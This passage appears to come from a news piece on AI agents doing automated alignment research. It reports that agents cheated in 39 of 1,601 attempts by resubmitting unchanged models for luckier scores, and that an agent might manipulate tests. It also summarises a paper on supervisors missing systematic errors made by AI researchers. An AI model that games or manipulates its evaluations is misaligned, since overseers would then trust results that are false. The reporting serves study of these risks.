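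The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent more intent on a high score might manipulate the tests.

A more basic limitation is that somebody has to name a problem and build tests for it before the agents can start. For example, Chen and colleagues' test for hallucination covers claims that a supplied text doesn't support, so it would miss a false statement about the law if the user supplied no text. They acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work on when a failure is rare or unknown, and suggest training a model to predict problems that might appear in the next generation of systems.

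*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily check, such as whether a set of tests is good enough to justify releasing a model. AI systems doing this research could make consistent mistakes that neither the systems nor their human supervisors would detect. A developer might then release a model, mistakenly believing that its gaps had been filled.
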